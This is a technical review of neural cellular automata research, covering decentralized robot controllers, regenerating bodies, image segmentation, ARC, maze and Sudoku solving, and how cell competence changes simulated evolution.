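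After each new reading, the cells run for 50 to 60 asynchronous updates, and the cart is pushed in the direction with the higher output. The team trained the rule with deep Q-learning, which gives the output for the chosen action the target

y = r + γ max<sub>a′</sub> Q(o′, a′)

Here r is the reward just received, o′ is the next set of readings, and Q is the grid's estimate of future reward. If the pole falls or the cart hits a wall, the target is the penalty of −100. Training still compares an output with a target, but in only one cell, and the target changes as the estimates improve.

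Direct training failed because the outputs settled at constant values regardless of the sensor readings. The researchers suspect that the gradient faded over the many updates between input and output. They solved the problem by first training the cells to output the average of all the readings, which connected the sensor cells to the output cells.

Training also included a sample pool, noise, and damage, which meant writing random numbers into a circle of cells. The table shows how many steps one trained model kept the pole balanced, averaged over 100 runs.

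| | No damage | Damage right after a new reading | Damage at any time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise | 13,273 | 2,598 | 392 |
| With noise | 1,296 | 740 | 346 |

Damage right after a reading left the cells at least 50 updates to recover before the next push. When damage could occur at any time, including just before a push, it shortened the runs much more, even though it occurred only half as often. The model had not trained on this timing either. A controller can thus repair its internal pattern too late to prevent failure. Noise is harmful because the two outputs are almost equal when the pole is nearly upright, so a small error can reverse the decision.

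The team also permanently replaced individual sensor cells with ordinary ones while noise and damage were present. Replacing either cart-position cell did not lower the score. Replacing one pole-angle cell had no clear effect, but replacing the other cut the score to 54 steps. The rule had not learned to use the two pole-angle cells interchangeably, so duplicating a sensor did not guarantee a backup.

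In *BraiNCA*, Pio-Lopez, Hartl and Levin (2026) moved on to a harder task, landing a simulated spacecraft in wind. They divided 256 cells into four regions, one for each action, and the cells' outputs determined how likely each action was. Every cell received all eight sensor readings, so the cells needed only three updates per action. The model learned to land in 84.3% of about 1,300 training runs. Adding long-range links between regions lowered this success rate to 77.4%, although such links had sped up learning when the task was to form a picture. Arranging the regions in a T shape that reflected the positions of the engines raised the rate to 88.4%. The paper calls this robustness, but the figures measure how reliably training succeeds, not how well a trained lander copes with damaged cells.

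### Adding and removing limbs

In *Learning to Control Self-Assembling Morphologies* (Pathak, Lu and colleagues, 2019), the modules build the body themselves. Each module is a limb, a cylinder with a motor at one end. It senses its own position and motion, contact at both ends, the height of the ground around it and the location of the nearest limb it could join. It can turn its motor, attach another limb or detach itself. Joined limbs share a reward, which is the height of the structure in one task and the distance travelled in another.

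The team trained the limbs in groups of six using PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that limits how far each update changes the controller's behaviour. They then changed the number of limbs without retraining. The paper gives the smaller limb count as three in some places and four in others.

| Task | Six limbs | Twelve limbs | Three or four limbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standing up | 17,518 | 19,796 | 10,839 |
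| Moving forward | 8.71 | 5.47 | 6.64 |

The shared controller kept working when the number of limbs changed, but extra limbs helped little. Twelve limbs could in principle build a tower twice as high as six, but going from six to twelve raised the standing score by only 13% and made forward movement worse. A central controller for a fixed chain of limbs could not run on a different number of limbs. After retraining on the smaller number, it scored 7,356 at standing up, less than the shared controller scored without retraining.

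Some of this advantage comes from assembly itself. When the researchers gave the shared controller a fixed body, it did better than the central controller but worse than the self-assembling limbs. They suggest that the limbs benefit from controlling small structures before larger ones.

In *One Policy to Control Them All*, Huang, Mordatch and Pathak (2020) kept each body fixed but trained one controller on many bodies at once. They made up to 15 variants each of standard simulated walkers, humanoids and cheetahs by removing limbs, and held back about a fifth of the variants for testing. The controller also earned high rewards on the held-back bodies.

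This worked only when messages travelled in both directions. The body is a tree with the torso as its root. Messages first pass from the outer limbs to the torso, then back out:

u<sub>k</sub> = f<sub>1</sub>(o<sub>k</sub>, messages from the limbs further out)

(a<sub>k</sub>, d<sub>k</sub>) = f<sub>2</sub>(u<sub>k</sub>, message from the limb further in)

Here u<sub>k</sub> is limb k's inward message and d<sub>k</sub> its outward one. A foot gets no information about the other leg if messages travel only inward, and the torso gets none about the legs if they travel only outward. One-way versions had some success learning to move walkers with four to seven limbs, but failed on those with two or three. A two-limbed walker has to hop, while larger ones alternate their legs, and the one-way versions could not represent such different gaits together.

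Sending the same message to both legs also causes trouble, because legs in the same state will then make the same movement. Huang and colleagues therefore let the torso send each leg a different message. Growing a lizard from a symmetrical seed poses a similar problem.

The torso's messages came to follow the rhythm of the gait, so the torso became a coordinating centre even though every limb ran the same networks. A walker with its left foot as the root did about as well, so the location of the centre was not critical. But all information between the two sides passes through the root, which makes it a single point of failure, like a brick in the guitar's neck.

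These tests are also easier than recovering from damage in a working robot. The experimenters removed limbs before a run began, and the simulator rebuilt the message tree to fit the new body. A robot that loses a leg while walking has to detect the loss while recovering its balance.

### Swimming with blocked joints

A module can also stop working while remaining in place. In *Neuroevolution of Decentralized Decision-Making in N-Bead Swimmers*, Hartl, Levin and Zöttl (2024) studied simulated microscopic swimmers made of beads in a row, connected by arms that lengthen and shorten. Each bead senses the lengths of the adjacent arms, its own and its neighbours' velocities, and their internal states. A shared network with 59 parameters then computes a proposed force and updates the bead's state. An evolutionary algorithm selected the networks whose swimmers moved fastest.

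The researchers evolved rules for swimmers of 3 to 100 beads and ran them on bodies of up to 300 beads. Most of the rules worked without retraining, and even those evolved on three-bead swimmers could drive a 300-bead body.

The forces on a free swimmer must add up to zero, and the team tried two ways of ensuring this. In the local version, each bead pushes or pulls only against its neighbour. In the global version, the simulator subtracts the average of all proposed forces from each one, which gives the beads a form of global feedback. With 100 beads, swimmers using the global version were about five times as fast, with waves of contraction spanning much of the body. Rules rarely failed when transferred to bodies of another size, but many of the failures occurred with the global version.

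To test fault tolerance, the researchers placed passive cargo beads in the arms of a 13-bead swimmer, which largely locked those arms. The swimmers kept moving until the number of blocked arms reached about 50% to 60% of the number of active beads. The rules evolved without blocked arms, so this is good evidence that they tolerate failed motors. But the cargo did not interrupt messages between beads, and every bead still ran the correct rule, so the result does not extend to broken connections or adversarial cells.

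### Regrown bodies that walk less well

Another response to damage is to rebuild the body. In *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata*, Horibe, Walker and Risi (2021) evolved update rules that grow a soft robot from one cell in ten steps. Each cell becomes stiff bone, soft passive tissue or one of two kinds of muscle that contract in turn. The finished robot's fitness is the distance it moves across the floor minus a penalty for each cell. Without this penalty, every robot became a box.

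The cells control only growth. A global signal drives all the muscles, so the study tests whether repairing the shape is enough to restore movement.

Horibe and colleagues chose three successful robots and removed one side of each. The original rules could not regrow the missing parts, so the researchers evolved a separate rule for each robot solely to restore its shape. The table below gives the distances they reported, and its last column shows the share of the lost distance that regrowth restored.

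| Robot | Wrong cells after regrowth | Distance when intact | When damaged | After regrowth | Lost distance regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biped | 11 | 40.4 | 27.2 | 35.1 | 60% |
| Tripod | 1 | 44.5 | 1.6 | 20.3 | 44% |
| Multiped | 62 | 42.7 | 5.4 | 9.6 | 11% |

The tripod recovered all but one cell of its original shape but less than half of its speed. The researchers think the missing cell had kept the robot from spinning. The biped's recovered shape had more errors, but it moved better, partly because its remaining half could already walk. Recovering a nearly perfect shape therefore does not ensure that a robot recovers its function, and some errors matter far more than others.

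The study's similarity score obscures this because it includes all 729 positions in the grid, 386 of which are on the outer edge and always empty. The multiped scores 91% on this measure, but only 82% of the positions that could hold a cell are correct. Evolving the repair rule for walking distance as well as similarity might have favored rules that restore the cells needed for walking. The table also covers only one damage test for each of three robots, so the percentages are not success rates.

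### Physical tiles and sensors

Work on physical NCAs has focused on sensing and agreement, as in the self-identifying bricks. Woiwode, Marten and Rosenhahn (2025), in *A Rotation-Invariant Embedded Platform for (Neural) Cellular Automata*, built 49-millimetre square tiles that connect magnetically on any side. Each tile has its own processor, battery and display, so it keeps its state when someone removes it from the group. The tiles have no motors, so people rearrange them by hand.

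The tiles classify the shape they form regardless of how each one is turned. During training, every simulated tile received a random orientation that it could not sense. Each tile always transmits a 1 in its first channel so that its neighbours can distinguish it from an empty space even when its other values are all zero. This lets the rule directly detect a missing tile, but not a faulty one that still transmits the 1.

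Average accuracy was about 84% for shapes of up to four tiles but only 40% for shapes of up to five, which include many more categories. Woiwode and colleagues also trained models on shapes that changed during a run. In tests where the shape changed every 1,000 steps, replacing 10% of the shapes during training gave the most stable results. When models were trained without changes, the tiles could keep giving the old answer after the shape changed.

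In *Neural Cellular Automata for Decentralized Sensing using a Soft Inductive Sensor Array*, Dacre, Bessone and colleagues (2025) applied neural cellular automata to sensing in distributed manipulators, which use many small actuators together to move objects. They also built a system to bridge the gap between simulation and hardware.

### Choosing messages, updates and sensors

The simulated controllers differ most in how much each module senses and how far information can travel before the body acts.

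| Controller | What a module senses | Communication per action | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole grid | Neighbouring cells; eight cells hold sensor readings | 50 to 60 updates | Constant outputs early in training; late damage |
| Lander grid | Neighbouring cells and all readings | 3 updates | Long-range links made training less reliable |
| Self-assembling limbs | Own motion, contact, ground and nearest limb | One pass towards the root | Extra limbs made forward movement worse |
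| One controller for many bodies | Own position, motion and joint range | One pass to the root and one back | One-way messages failed on small walkers |
| Bead swimmers | Adjacent arms and beads | 1 update | Movement failed with too many blocked arms |

If only a few modules have sensors, their signals need time to reach the rest of the body. In *NCPU*, Zhechev and Walas (2026) measured such a delay in NCAs that add binary numbers. Each extra position a carried digit had to cross added about 3.5 updates, and a chain of eight took 33 to 35 in total. Reading the output after 20 updates would often give a wrong answer.

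Running a model for longer can make its answers less accurate. The adders were trained on rollouts of 64 to 128 steps, and at step 256 three of the four models tested were still correct for only 2% to 69% of inputs. The cart-pole grid avoided this problem, probably because it was trained with a sample pool. Zhechev and Walas also had to switch off the living-cell mask, which helps a picture keep its outline but can stop a controller from working by turning off cells that signals need to cross.

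Every update also takes time on physical modules. The self-identifying bricks took about three seconds per cycle. At that speed, the 50 updates that the cart-pole grid needs for one push would take two and a half minutes, far too long to keep the pole from falling. Giving every module the full set of readings reduces the wait, but it requires a channel shared by all modules, and a failure in that channel could affect the whole body at once.

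## Using local cells to segment images and solve puzzles

Cells that label an image or solve a puzzle can keep updating until their answer stops changing, whereas a robot's controller has to act before the robot falls. In many of these labeling and puzzle tasks, the right answer for one cell depends on a distant part of the input, such as the exit of a maze. Researchers can therefore use them to test what cells can achieve through local communication, and compare the results with those of networks that take in the whole input at once.

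### Putting a task on the grid

As in the digit classifier, each cell usually has hidden channels, output channels for its current answer, and fixed input channels for its part of the problem, such as the colour of a pixel. After a set number of steps, the program reads the output channels of all cells.

*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, a study from September 2026, uses the same scheme for puzzles. Each maze cell starts as a wall, an endpoint or an open cell, and the cells have to identify the open cells on the path between the endpoints. All the channels of a wall cell are fixed, so signals can't pass through walls and have to follow the corridors. Two cells on either side of a wall may need hundreds of steps to affect each other.

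### Separating pets from their background

Segmentation means assigning every pixel of an image to a region. In *Image segmentation via Cellular Automata*, Sandler, Zhmoginov and colleagues (2020) trained cells to label photographs of cats and dogs as animal, background or boundary. The colours around a cell in the middle of a black patch could belong to fur or a sofa, so the cell needs information from further away.

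The cells had 40 steps to find the answer, but backpropagation usually covered only ten steps at a time. Between these short rollouts, the program sometimes changed the image, the cell states or both, so the cells also had to correct labels left over from another photograph.

This made the segmentation last longer, but it still deteriorated after several changes of image. The researchers solved the problem with a reset gate:

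s<sub>i</sub> ← r<sub>i</sub>z<sub>i</sub> + (1 − r<sub>i</sub>)(s<sub>i</sub> + Δ<sub>i</sub>)

Here Δ<sub>i</sub> is the usual change of state, z<sub>i</sub> is random noise, and the network computes r<sub>i</sub>, a number between 0 and 1. If r<sub>i</sub> is close to 1, the cell discards its state and starts again from noise. This gate made the numbers in the cells level off during long runs, where they had otherwise kept growing, much as they did in the flickering digits.

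The usual measure of accuracy is intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true region divided by the number in at least one of them. If the two regions have the same area, an IoU of 80% means that about 89% of each region overlaps the other. A model with 8,400 parameters scored 76% for the animal and 43% for the boundary, and one with 32,300 parameters scored 80% and 48%.

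The highest score for the animal, 80.7%, came from a model with instance normalisation, which rescales each channel using its average and spread over the whole image. This gives every cell a little global information. The model that scored 80% had no normalisation, so the cells could do nearly as well without this information, but training without normalisation sometimes failed completely.

Larger images were harder. A grid of 48×48 cells that received a compressed version of a 96×96 image did better than a grid of 96×96 cells and ran about four times as fast. Shorter distances between cells may partly explain this.

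The segmentation cells are also vulnerable to adversarial images. Sandler and colleagues replaced the animal in a photograph with plain grey, then used gradients to find a faint pattern within the grey area that made the cells label a large region as a pet. The pattern also changed labels outside the area it covered. The misleading information comes from the image, which the cells read again at every step. Every cell still runs the original rule, so checking for altered weights would not detect the attack. The researchers show one such image and give no success rate.

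### Medical images on small devices

Lemke, Ihm and colleagues (2026) write in their review, *Applications of Neural Cellular Automata*, that medical imaging has become a major application of NCAs. nnU-Net, the standard method for medical segmentation, typically produces models of several hundred megabytes. NCAs are far smaller and, according to the review, often as accurate as the best models.

Strictly local cells struggle with high-resolution scans because a signal needs 160 steps to travel from the centre of an image 320 pixels wide to its edge. Med-NCA, a design from 2023, uses two automata. One works on a grid with a quarter of the resolution, where a signal covers the same distance in 40 steps. The other refines the result at full resolution and trains on small random patches. A later model extends this to three-dimensional scans, and another uses five scales. These designs make NCAs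 practical, but their success is weaker evidence that local communication is enough, because the coarse grids let signals cross the image in fewer steps.

Small models also need less bandwidth to send between devices. In federated learning, hospitals or phones train a shared model by exchanging parameters instead of patients' images. Lemke and colleagues report that an NCA trained in this way was about as accurate as two larger networks, a U-Net and a TransUNet, and needed much less communication.

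A small model can still be slow, because it has to run many times. Med-NCA took about 30 minutes to segment one 320×320 slice on a first-generation Raspberry Pi, a cheap single-board computer, but a few seconds on an ordinary graphics processor. Another NCA, designed for cameras that patients swallow, takes three seconds per image on a microcontroller.

*rNCA* (2025) uses an automaton to repair segmentations. Its training program corrupts correct outlines of organs and teaches the cells to restore them. The trained automaton can correct faulty outlines that other models produce. It has to learn which kinds of shape are plausible, because it has no single picture to return to, as the lizard's rule does.

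### Cellular layers in vision transformers

NCAs can also be part of a larger network. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and uses attention to let every patch take information from every other. In *AdaNCA*, Xu, Zhang and Süsstrunk (2024) inserted two or three small NCAs between the layers of each of four vision transformers. Each patch acts as a cell, and each NCA runs for two to five steps. They trained the combined networks from scratch on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in 1,000 categories.

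They then attacked the networks with PGD, a method that makes small changes to an image's pixels to cause a wrong classification. The NCAs updated at random during training but not during these tests. Random updates could have hidden the gradients that the attack uses and made the networks look more robust than they were.

| Transformer | Accuracy without attack, original | With NCAs | Accuracy under attack, original | With NCAs |
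|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVT | 82.7% | 83.3% | 29.9% | 36.7% |
| FAN | 83.9% | 84.1% | 15.0% | 20.3% |
| Swin | 83.4% | 83.7% | 21.3% | 24.1% |
| ConViT | 82.4% | 83.2% | 21.2% | 29.2% |

The NCAs added about 3% to the number of parameters. To check whether size explained the gains, Xu and colleagues enlarged Swin and ConViT with extra ordinary layers. Under attack, the enlarged versions scored 22.8% and 24.1%, so size could account for about half of Swin's gain but much less of ConViT's. Under another attack, APGD-DLR, the enlarged Swin scored 15.9% and Swin with NCAs scored 25.1%. All these networks still misclassify most images under attack.

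The researchers also removed parts of the design one at a time, using a smaller transformer and 100 categories. The original network kept 12.3% of its accuracy under attack, and the one with NCAs kept 22.4%. The NCA version kept 19.6% without random updates, 19.3% with a fixed number of steps, and 19.0% with a separate rule for each step. The features that help patterns persist also seem to help here, although no single one explains most of the gain.

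But the inserted NCAs do not settle into a stable state. After training on three to five steps, they produced meaningless output when run for a sixth. The transformer's own layers also still connect all the patches, so the results show that local layers can make a global network more robust, but don't show that a purely local network would be more robust.

### One automaton per puzzle

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids of up to 30×30 cells. Each puzzle has a few pairs of input and output grids. The solver has to infer the transformation, such as filling enclosed areas with yellow, and apply it to a new grid. The solver may submit two answers.

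Early work used simplified puzzles with a single row of cells. *CAX* (2024) reports that a neural cellular automaton solved 98% of the tests for one type of movement puzzle, while GPT-4 solved 34%.

In *ARC-NCA*, Guichard, Reimers and colleagues (2025) tackled the original two-dimensional puzzles by training a new automaton on each puzzle's examples. They excluded puzzles in which the grid changes size, which left 262. The standard NCA solved 10.7%, and the best version of EngramNCA, their model with private memory, solved 12.9%. Four models together solved 17.6%, but that figure allows four answers per puzzle. Many failures were close. For example, one automaton reached the exact solution during the run but then settled into a state with one wrong pixel.

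*Neural Cellular Automata for ARC-AGI* describes a similar experiment on easier puzzles from the public training set. Rules with about 10,000 parameters solved 23 of 172 suitable puzzles. Training error fell almost to zero on 95 puzzles, but the rules solved only about a dozen of these, so most had fitted the examples without learning the intended transformation. One successful rule learned to draw a spiral from small examples and could then draw one on a grid of 100×100 cells.

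The automata did especially poorly on puzzles that needed coordination over long distances, because cells often settled on an answer before the relevant information had reached them. The main experiments allowed only ten steps, so a cell could receive information from at most ten cells away, a third of the width of the largest grids.

### Mazes much larger than those in training

*Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata*, the 2026 study, gave cells far more time. Its smallest model has about 10,000 parameters and trained for three minutes on 9×9 mazes, each with one solution. The study compares this model with DeepThink, a recurrent convolutional network with 784,000 parameters.

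| Maze size | NCA, steps | NCA, solved | DeepThink, steps | DeepThink, solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13×13 | 300 | 100% | 100 | 99.9% |
| 59×59 | 2,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 201×201 | 13,000 | 100% | 2,000 | 74.0% |

The largest mazes have about 500 times the area of the training mazes. The NCA took more steps than DeepThink to solve one, but needed about a fortieth as many arithmetic operations.

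Local cells can solve a loop-free maze of any size with a simple hand-written rule. Every open cell starts out marked as part of the path. At each step, a cell loses its mark if it is not an endpoint and has fewer than two marked neighbours. This removes every dead end from its tip inwards until only the path remains. A dead end of 500 cells takes 500 steps to disappear, or about 625 if each cell updates with a probability of 0.8, as in the study. The trained cells do something similar. They explore many routes in parallel, then waves of changes travel back from the dead ends and erase them.

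The study also tested 30×30 mazes with several possible routes, where the correct path has at least 110 cells. These mazes allow a comparison between an NCA and TRM, a small model in which every cell can take information from every other at each step. TRM solved 787 of 1,000 mazes and the NCA solved 790. On the mazes that both solved, TRM needed about three prediction steps on average, each with several internal updates, and the NCA needed 42. Local communication made the solution slower but no less accurate. An observer can also watch the NCA's path form, while TRM's answer appears almost at once.

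### Sudoku and the use of many runs

Each digit in a Sudoku must be unique in its row, column and block, so local cells need information from beyond their immediate neighbours. In this study, no two cells are more than four steps apart because the grid is small and its opposite edges are connected.

The Sudoku cells also don't all follow exactly the same rule. They share an update network, but the weights a cell uses to combine its neighbours' states depend on its position. This can help a cell distinguish the borders between blocks, but it also means the grid can't simply be enlarged the way a maze can.

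On hard boards, the cells sometimes reach a nearly correct solution with a few conflicting digits. In one example, this happened at step 60. The number of conflicts then rose, and the cells found the correct solution by step 250 without a central program directing them to undo earlier choices.

The starting states and updates are random, so runs on the same board can end differently. The program can therefore run many copies and choose the answer whose cells have the highest average confidence. The table compares the NCA with PTRM, a version of TRM with random variation, and AKOrN, a network of artificial oscillators. Brackets show the number of parallel runs.

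| Task | Model | Parameters | Solved in one run | Solved with many runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30×30 mazes | NCA | 41,000 | 86.6% | 89.2% (128) |
| | PTRM | 7 million | 83.8% | 86.7% (100) |
| Sudoku with fewer clues than in training | NCA | 160,000 | 66.1% | 98.5% (2,048) |
| | AKOrN | 3 million | 51.7% | 89.5% (4,096) |
| Sudoku-Extreme | NCA | 603,000 | 75.6% | 92.7% (512) |
| | PTRM | 5 million | 87.3% | 98.8% (100) |

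The maze scores count only exact matches with one reference path, so they understate how often the NCA found a valid path. With many runs, more than 98% of its answers were valid.

Sudoku-Extreme contains boards that require extensive guessing and backtracking. The NCA is much smaller than PTRM, but with many runs it needed slightly more arithmetic and solved fewer boards. Choosing among the runs is a global operation that the cells don't perform, so the single-run score of 75.6% better measures what one local collective can do.

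Many of the parallel runs arrive at the same board. The researchers saved work by comparing them at regular intervals, keeping at most three copies of each candidate and halving the total number of runs. If the program divides a run into m equal stages and halves the number after each stage but the last, the cost falls to

(2 − 2<sup>−(m−1)</sup>) / m

of the original. With eight stages, this is about 25%, and it had little effect on accuracy in long runs.

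### One model for many ARC puzzles

For ARC-AGI-1, the researchers trained one NCA on many puzzles, then adjusted it to each test puzzle using that puzzle's examples. Each cell received a learned code for the current puzzle. When given the same new shape with different codes, the NCA transformed it differently, such as by filling the enclosed areas or the open ones.

The program created 51 versions of each puzzle by reflecting or rotating it and swapping colours. It ran each version 64 times and submitted the two most common answers. TRM and LoopViT, a transformer that alternates global and local attention, also combined many runs.

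| Model | Parameters | Solved with two attempts | Trillions of operations per grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCA | 3.5 million | 48.8% | 2,400 |
| TRM | 7 million | 44.6% | 3,800 |
| LoopViT, small | 3.8 million | 60.1% | 80 |
| LoopViT, large | 17.6 million | 65.8% | 221 |

This is a large improvement on the 12.9% scored in 2025, although the earlier models were not trained on other puzzles and had far fewer runs. A single run of the new NCA solved about 28%. When the program could submit 64 answers, the score rose to 60.3%, so the cells often found a correct solution that the vote did not select.

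The small LoopViT, however, has almost the same number of parameters as the neural cellular automaton but solved more puzzles with about a thirtieth of the computation. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde trained another small transformer from scratch in an hour and a half on one graphics card.

Large models score much higher than NCAs on these puzzles. Guichard and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 had already reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by 2025, using 1,024 samples per puzzle. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that the winner of the 2026 competition scored 91.25% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The NCA result is interesting because it shows how much strictly local communication can achieve, not because it is a competitive way to solve these puzzles.

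### Solving Sudoku from pixels

In the puzzles so far, each cell received a symbol. *Reasoning with Neural Cellular Automata* also includes a Sudoku in which the cells are the pixels of a 256×256 image with handwritten clues. The cells have to recognise the clues, solve the puzzle and draw the missing digits. The clues appear only in the starting image, and the cells can overwrite them.

The model has 2.1 million parameters and trained for three days on 64 specialised processors. It first redrew each clue in a standard form and filled the empty squares with a blur of all the digits, then gradually replaced the blurs with answers. It solved 87.8% of new puzzles of the difficulty used in training, but only 18.9% of harder ones.

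Distance may explain part of this fall. Neighbouring digits are 28 pixels apart, so information needs 28 steps to travel between matching points instead of one. The model's 3,072 steps on the harder puzzles are enough to cover that distance about 110 times. Running it beyond the 1,024 steps used in training raised the score from about 8% to 19%. But the model also trained only on easy puzzles, which could also have contributed to the fall, and the experiment does not separate the two causes.

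### Training cells to recover from wrong states

The maze and Sudoku models are trained with a sample pool and three disturbances: adding noise, erasing circular regions, and sometimes replacing one puzzle with another while keeping the cells' other states. When the researchers removed the pool or the disturbances, the models generalised worse to larger mazes and harder Sudokus. Random updates mattered most for Sudoku, perhaps because they help the cells leave nearly correct solutions. The researchers trained each variant three times.

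The pool of stored states can't by itself explain the success on large mazes. Training replaced a quarter of each batch with fresh puzzles, so a stored state lasted about four rollouts, or 400 steps, on average, while the largest mazes took up to 13,000 steps. The rule must have learned updates that remain correct however often they are repeated, and training on disturbed states makes it harder to rely on one memorised route to the answer.

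On Sudoku-Extreme, adding noise during the first quarter of each test run raised the score slightly, from 91.9% to 92.7%.

### Damage in the middle of a computation

The rule that grows a lizard always restores the same picture, so its parameters can store the target. A maze rule has to restore a path it has never produced before, which it can find only by using the maze. This requires robustness of computation rather than form, and it is harder to judge by eye because a repaired path can look convincing and still lead to a dead end.

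The maze cells show this kind of robustness. At step 6,000, the researchers erased circular patches of cell states in 201×201 mazes, and the cells repaired their paths and went on to solve the rest of each maze. Training had included erased circles, but never on this scale.

The walls and endpoints are fixed inputs, so the damage erased the cells' unfinished work but left the maze intact. The cells could work out the missing part again from the maze and the surrounding answers. If the damage had also removed walls, the original solution might not have been recoverable. The pixel Sudoku would be a stricter test because its cells can overwrite the clues.

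The perfect score on large mazes does not imply resistance to adversarial or corrupted cells. In the hand-written maze rule, one cell that falsely acts as an endpoint is enough to preserve a whole dead end, however long the others keep updating.

In the same study, cells could also adjust how often they updated. Cells with a confidence above 0.95 updated with a probability of 0.4, and the rest with 0.8. On undamaged mazes, this took 29% more steps than a uniform rate but 29% fewer cell updates in total. After damage, activity concentrated in the erased patches and the unsolved parts of the maze. The cells finished in 6% fewer steps than with a uniform rate and needed about half as many updates. Erased cells are easy to find this way because they lose their confidence. A region that is confidently wrong would instead update less often, which could delay its correction.

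## Measuring how capable cells change evolution

The maze and Sudoku cells could recover from wrong states while solving a problem. Cells with this ability could also change evolution. Selection acts on an organism's body rather than directly on the genes it passes on. If cells correct a flawed starting arrangement as the body develops, an organism with poor genes can end up with the same body as one with good genes, so selection cannot favor the better genes. This could speed up evolution because fewer flaws would be fatal, but it could also stop the genes from improving. Levin and colleagues have measured both effects in simulations.

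### Two genotypes with the same body

*Cellular Competency during Development Alters Evolutionary Dynamics in an Artificial Embryogeny Model* (Shreesha and Levin, 2023) uses artificial embryos that are much simpler than NCAs. Each embryo is a row of 50 cells, and each cell holds a number from 1 to 50. The cells have no neural networks or hidden channels. In a perfect body, the numbers are in ascending order. Fitness is the share of all pairs of cells that are in the right order, so a random row scores about 0.5.

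Before selection, a "competent" embryo can improve the order of its cells by swapping neighbours, up to a set number of times, while a "hardwired" embryo cannot. Offspring inherit the order from before any swaps.

A row of five cells, which has ten pairs, is enough to show the effect. Genotype A, 1 2 4 3 5, has one pair in the wrong order, and genotype B, 2 1 4 5 3, has three.

| Swaps allowed | Fitness of A after development | Fitness of B after development |
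|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

With three swaps, both bodies are perfect, so selection can no longer favour A. A mutation that turned A into B would not harm the body, but the offspring would inherit all three errors.

Each swap of two neighbours in the wrong order corrects exactly one pair. If G is the fitness of the inherited order, k is the number of swaps and P is the number of pairs, the fitness after development is

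F = min(1, G + k/P)

When all embryos have the same k, the swaps raise every embryo's fitness by the same amount until some reach 1. Up to that point, selection ranks the embryos exactly as it would without swaps. Embryos that reach 1 have perfect bodies, so selection no longer favors one over another, even if their genes differ.

### Faster evolution, poorer genes

Shreesha and Levin evolved populations of 100 embryos. In each generation, the fittest tenth survived and produced offspring by exchanging parts of their rows, and random mutations followed. The first column below can be calculated from the formula, since 50 cells form 1,225 pairs. The other two columns show the generation in which the best embryo reached each level of fitness.

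| Swaps allowed | Order needed at the start for a perfect body | Generations to fitness 0.9 | Generations to fitness 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 42 | 250 |
| 20 | 98% | 36 | 93 |
| 100 | 92% | 19 | 37 |
| 400 | 67% | 2 | 5 |

Competent embryos reached perfect fitness much sooner, but mostly because their genes didn't have to improve as much. With 100 swaps, an inherited order that is 92% correct is enough for perfect fitness, and the population reached that level in 37 generations. The hardwired population took 42 generations to reach 90%, so its genes improved at a similar rate. The inherited order then levelled off in the competent populations but kept improving in the hardwired one.

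Competent embryos could also displace hardwired ones in mixed populations of 200. With 75 swaps, they grew from 10% of the population to take over within three generations. When they started with only five embryos, they reached equal numbers with the hardwired ones but did not overtake them, even with 95 swaps.

In another experiment, the number of swaps was itself a gene, which started between 1 and 15 and could mutate to any value up to 500. In the fittest embryos, it rose quickly and eventually settled around 470. Within about 20 generations, the correlation between the fitness of the inherited order and fitness after development had fallen to zero, so selection could no longer pick out the better orders. Shreesha and Levin report that the inherited order ended up 52% correct, barely better than random. This figure is hard to reconcile with the number of swaps, because 470 swaps can fully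 sort a row only if at least 62% of its pairs are already in the right order, but the loss of correlation does not depend on the exact figure.

Swaps did not reduce fitness in this experiment, so selection did not favor using fewer. Shreesha and Levin then subtracted 0.0001 from an embryo's fitness for each swap it was allowed. A useful swap still raised fitness overall, since correcting one pair adds about 0.0008. But an embryo that inherited the right order did not need the swap and could avoid the penalty. Over 3,000 generations, bodies remained as good as before, while the inherited order kept improving and the number of swaps fell.

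This is an example of the Baldwin effect, in which abilities that organisms first develop during their lives can later become inherited. James Mark Baldwin proposed it in 1896.

### Evolving the cells' behaviour

Shreesha and Levin wrote the sorting procedure themselves, so evolution could change only how many times the cells used it. In *Evolutionary Implications of Self-Assembling Cybernetic Materials with Collective Problem-Solving Intelligence*, Hartl, Risi and Levin (2024) let the behaviour evolve as well. Their system is an NCA whose cells must form a Czech flag on an 8×8 grid in 25 steps.

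The genome contains 256 starting values, four for each cell, and the parameters of the shared update network, which number 164 or 192 depending on the network's design. An evolutionary algorithm selected the starting values and parameters together, much as others did for swimmers and soft robots. Each cell averages the signals from itself and its neighbours, so it cannot tell left from right, and any directional information has to come from the starting values.

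Hartl and colleagues varied competence by changing the cells' update probability. At a probability of 0, the cells are passive, so the starting values must already form the flag. The researchers also added random noise to every channel at every step, with a standard deviation between 0 and 0.5.

| Noise | Update probability with the fastest evolution |
|---|---|
| None or very little | About 0 |
| 0.125 | 0.25 |
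| 0.25 to 0.5 | 0.5 |

With noise of 0.375 or more, passive cells never solved the task within 2,000 generations. Uncorrected noise of 0.5 per step would add up to about 2.5 over 25 steps, and cell values can only range from −3 to 3, so even the best starting pattern is likely to lose some of its colours. Active cells can correct the errors as they appear.

Hartl and colleagues conclude that evolution proceeds much faster with competent cells, but this holds only when there is noise. Perfectly reliable updates were not the best setting at any noise level. The researchers suspect that untrained networks destroy good starting patterns early in evolution, and that skipping some updates limits this damage.

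When the update probability could also evolve, it usually fell towards 0 without noise and rose towards 1 with strong noise. A few populations without noise kept a high value, probably because they lost the lower ones early. Giving each cell several copies of its decision network made little difference for the flag, but for a 9×9 smiley face, competent cells evolved faster than passive ones only with at least four copies.

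Evolved rules also adapted quickly to new targets. With high competence, populations that could already form the Czech flag needed about 10 to 20 generations to form other flags, compared with well over 100 to learn the Czech flag from scratch. However, the new flags were simpler, used the same colours, and included three that were a single colour.

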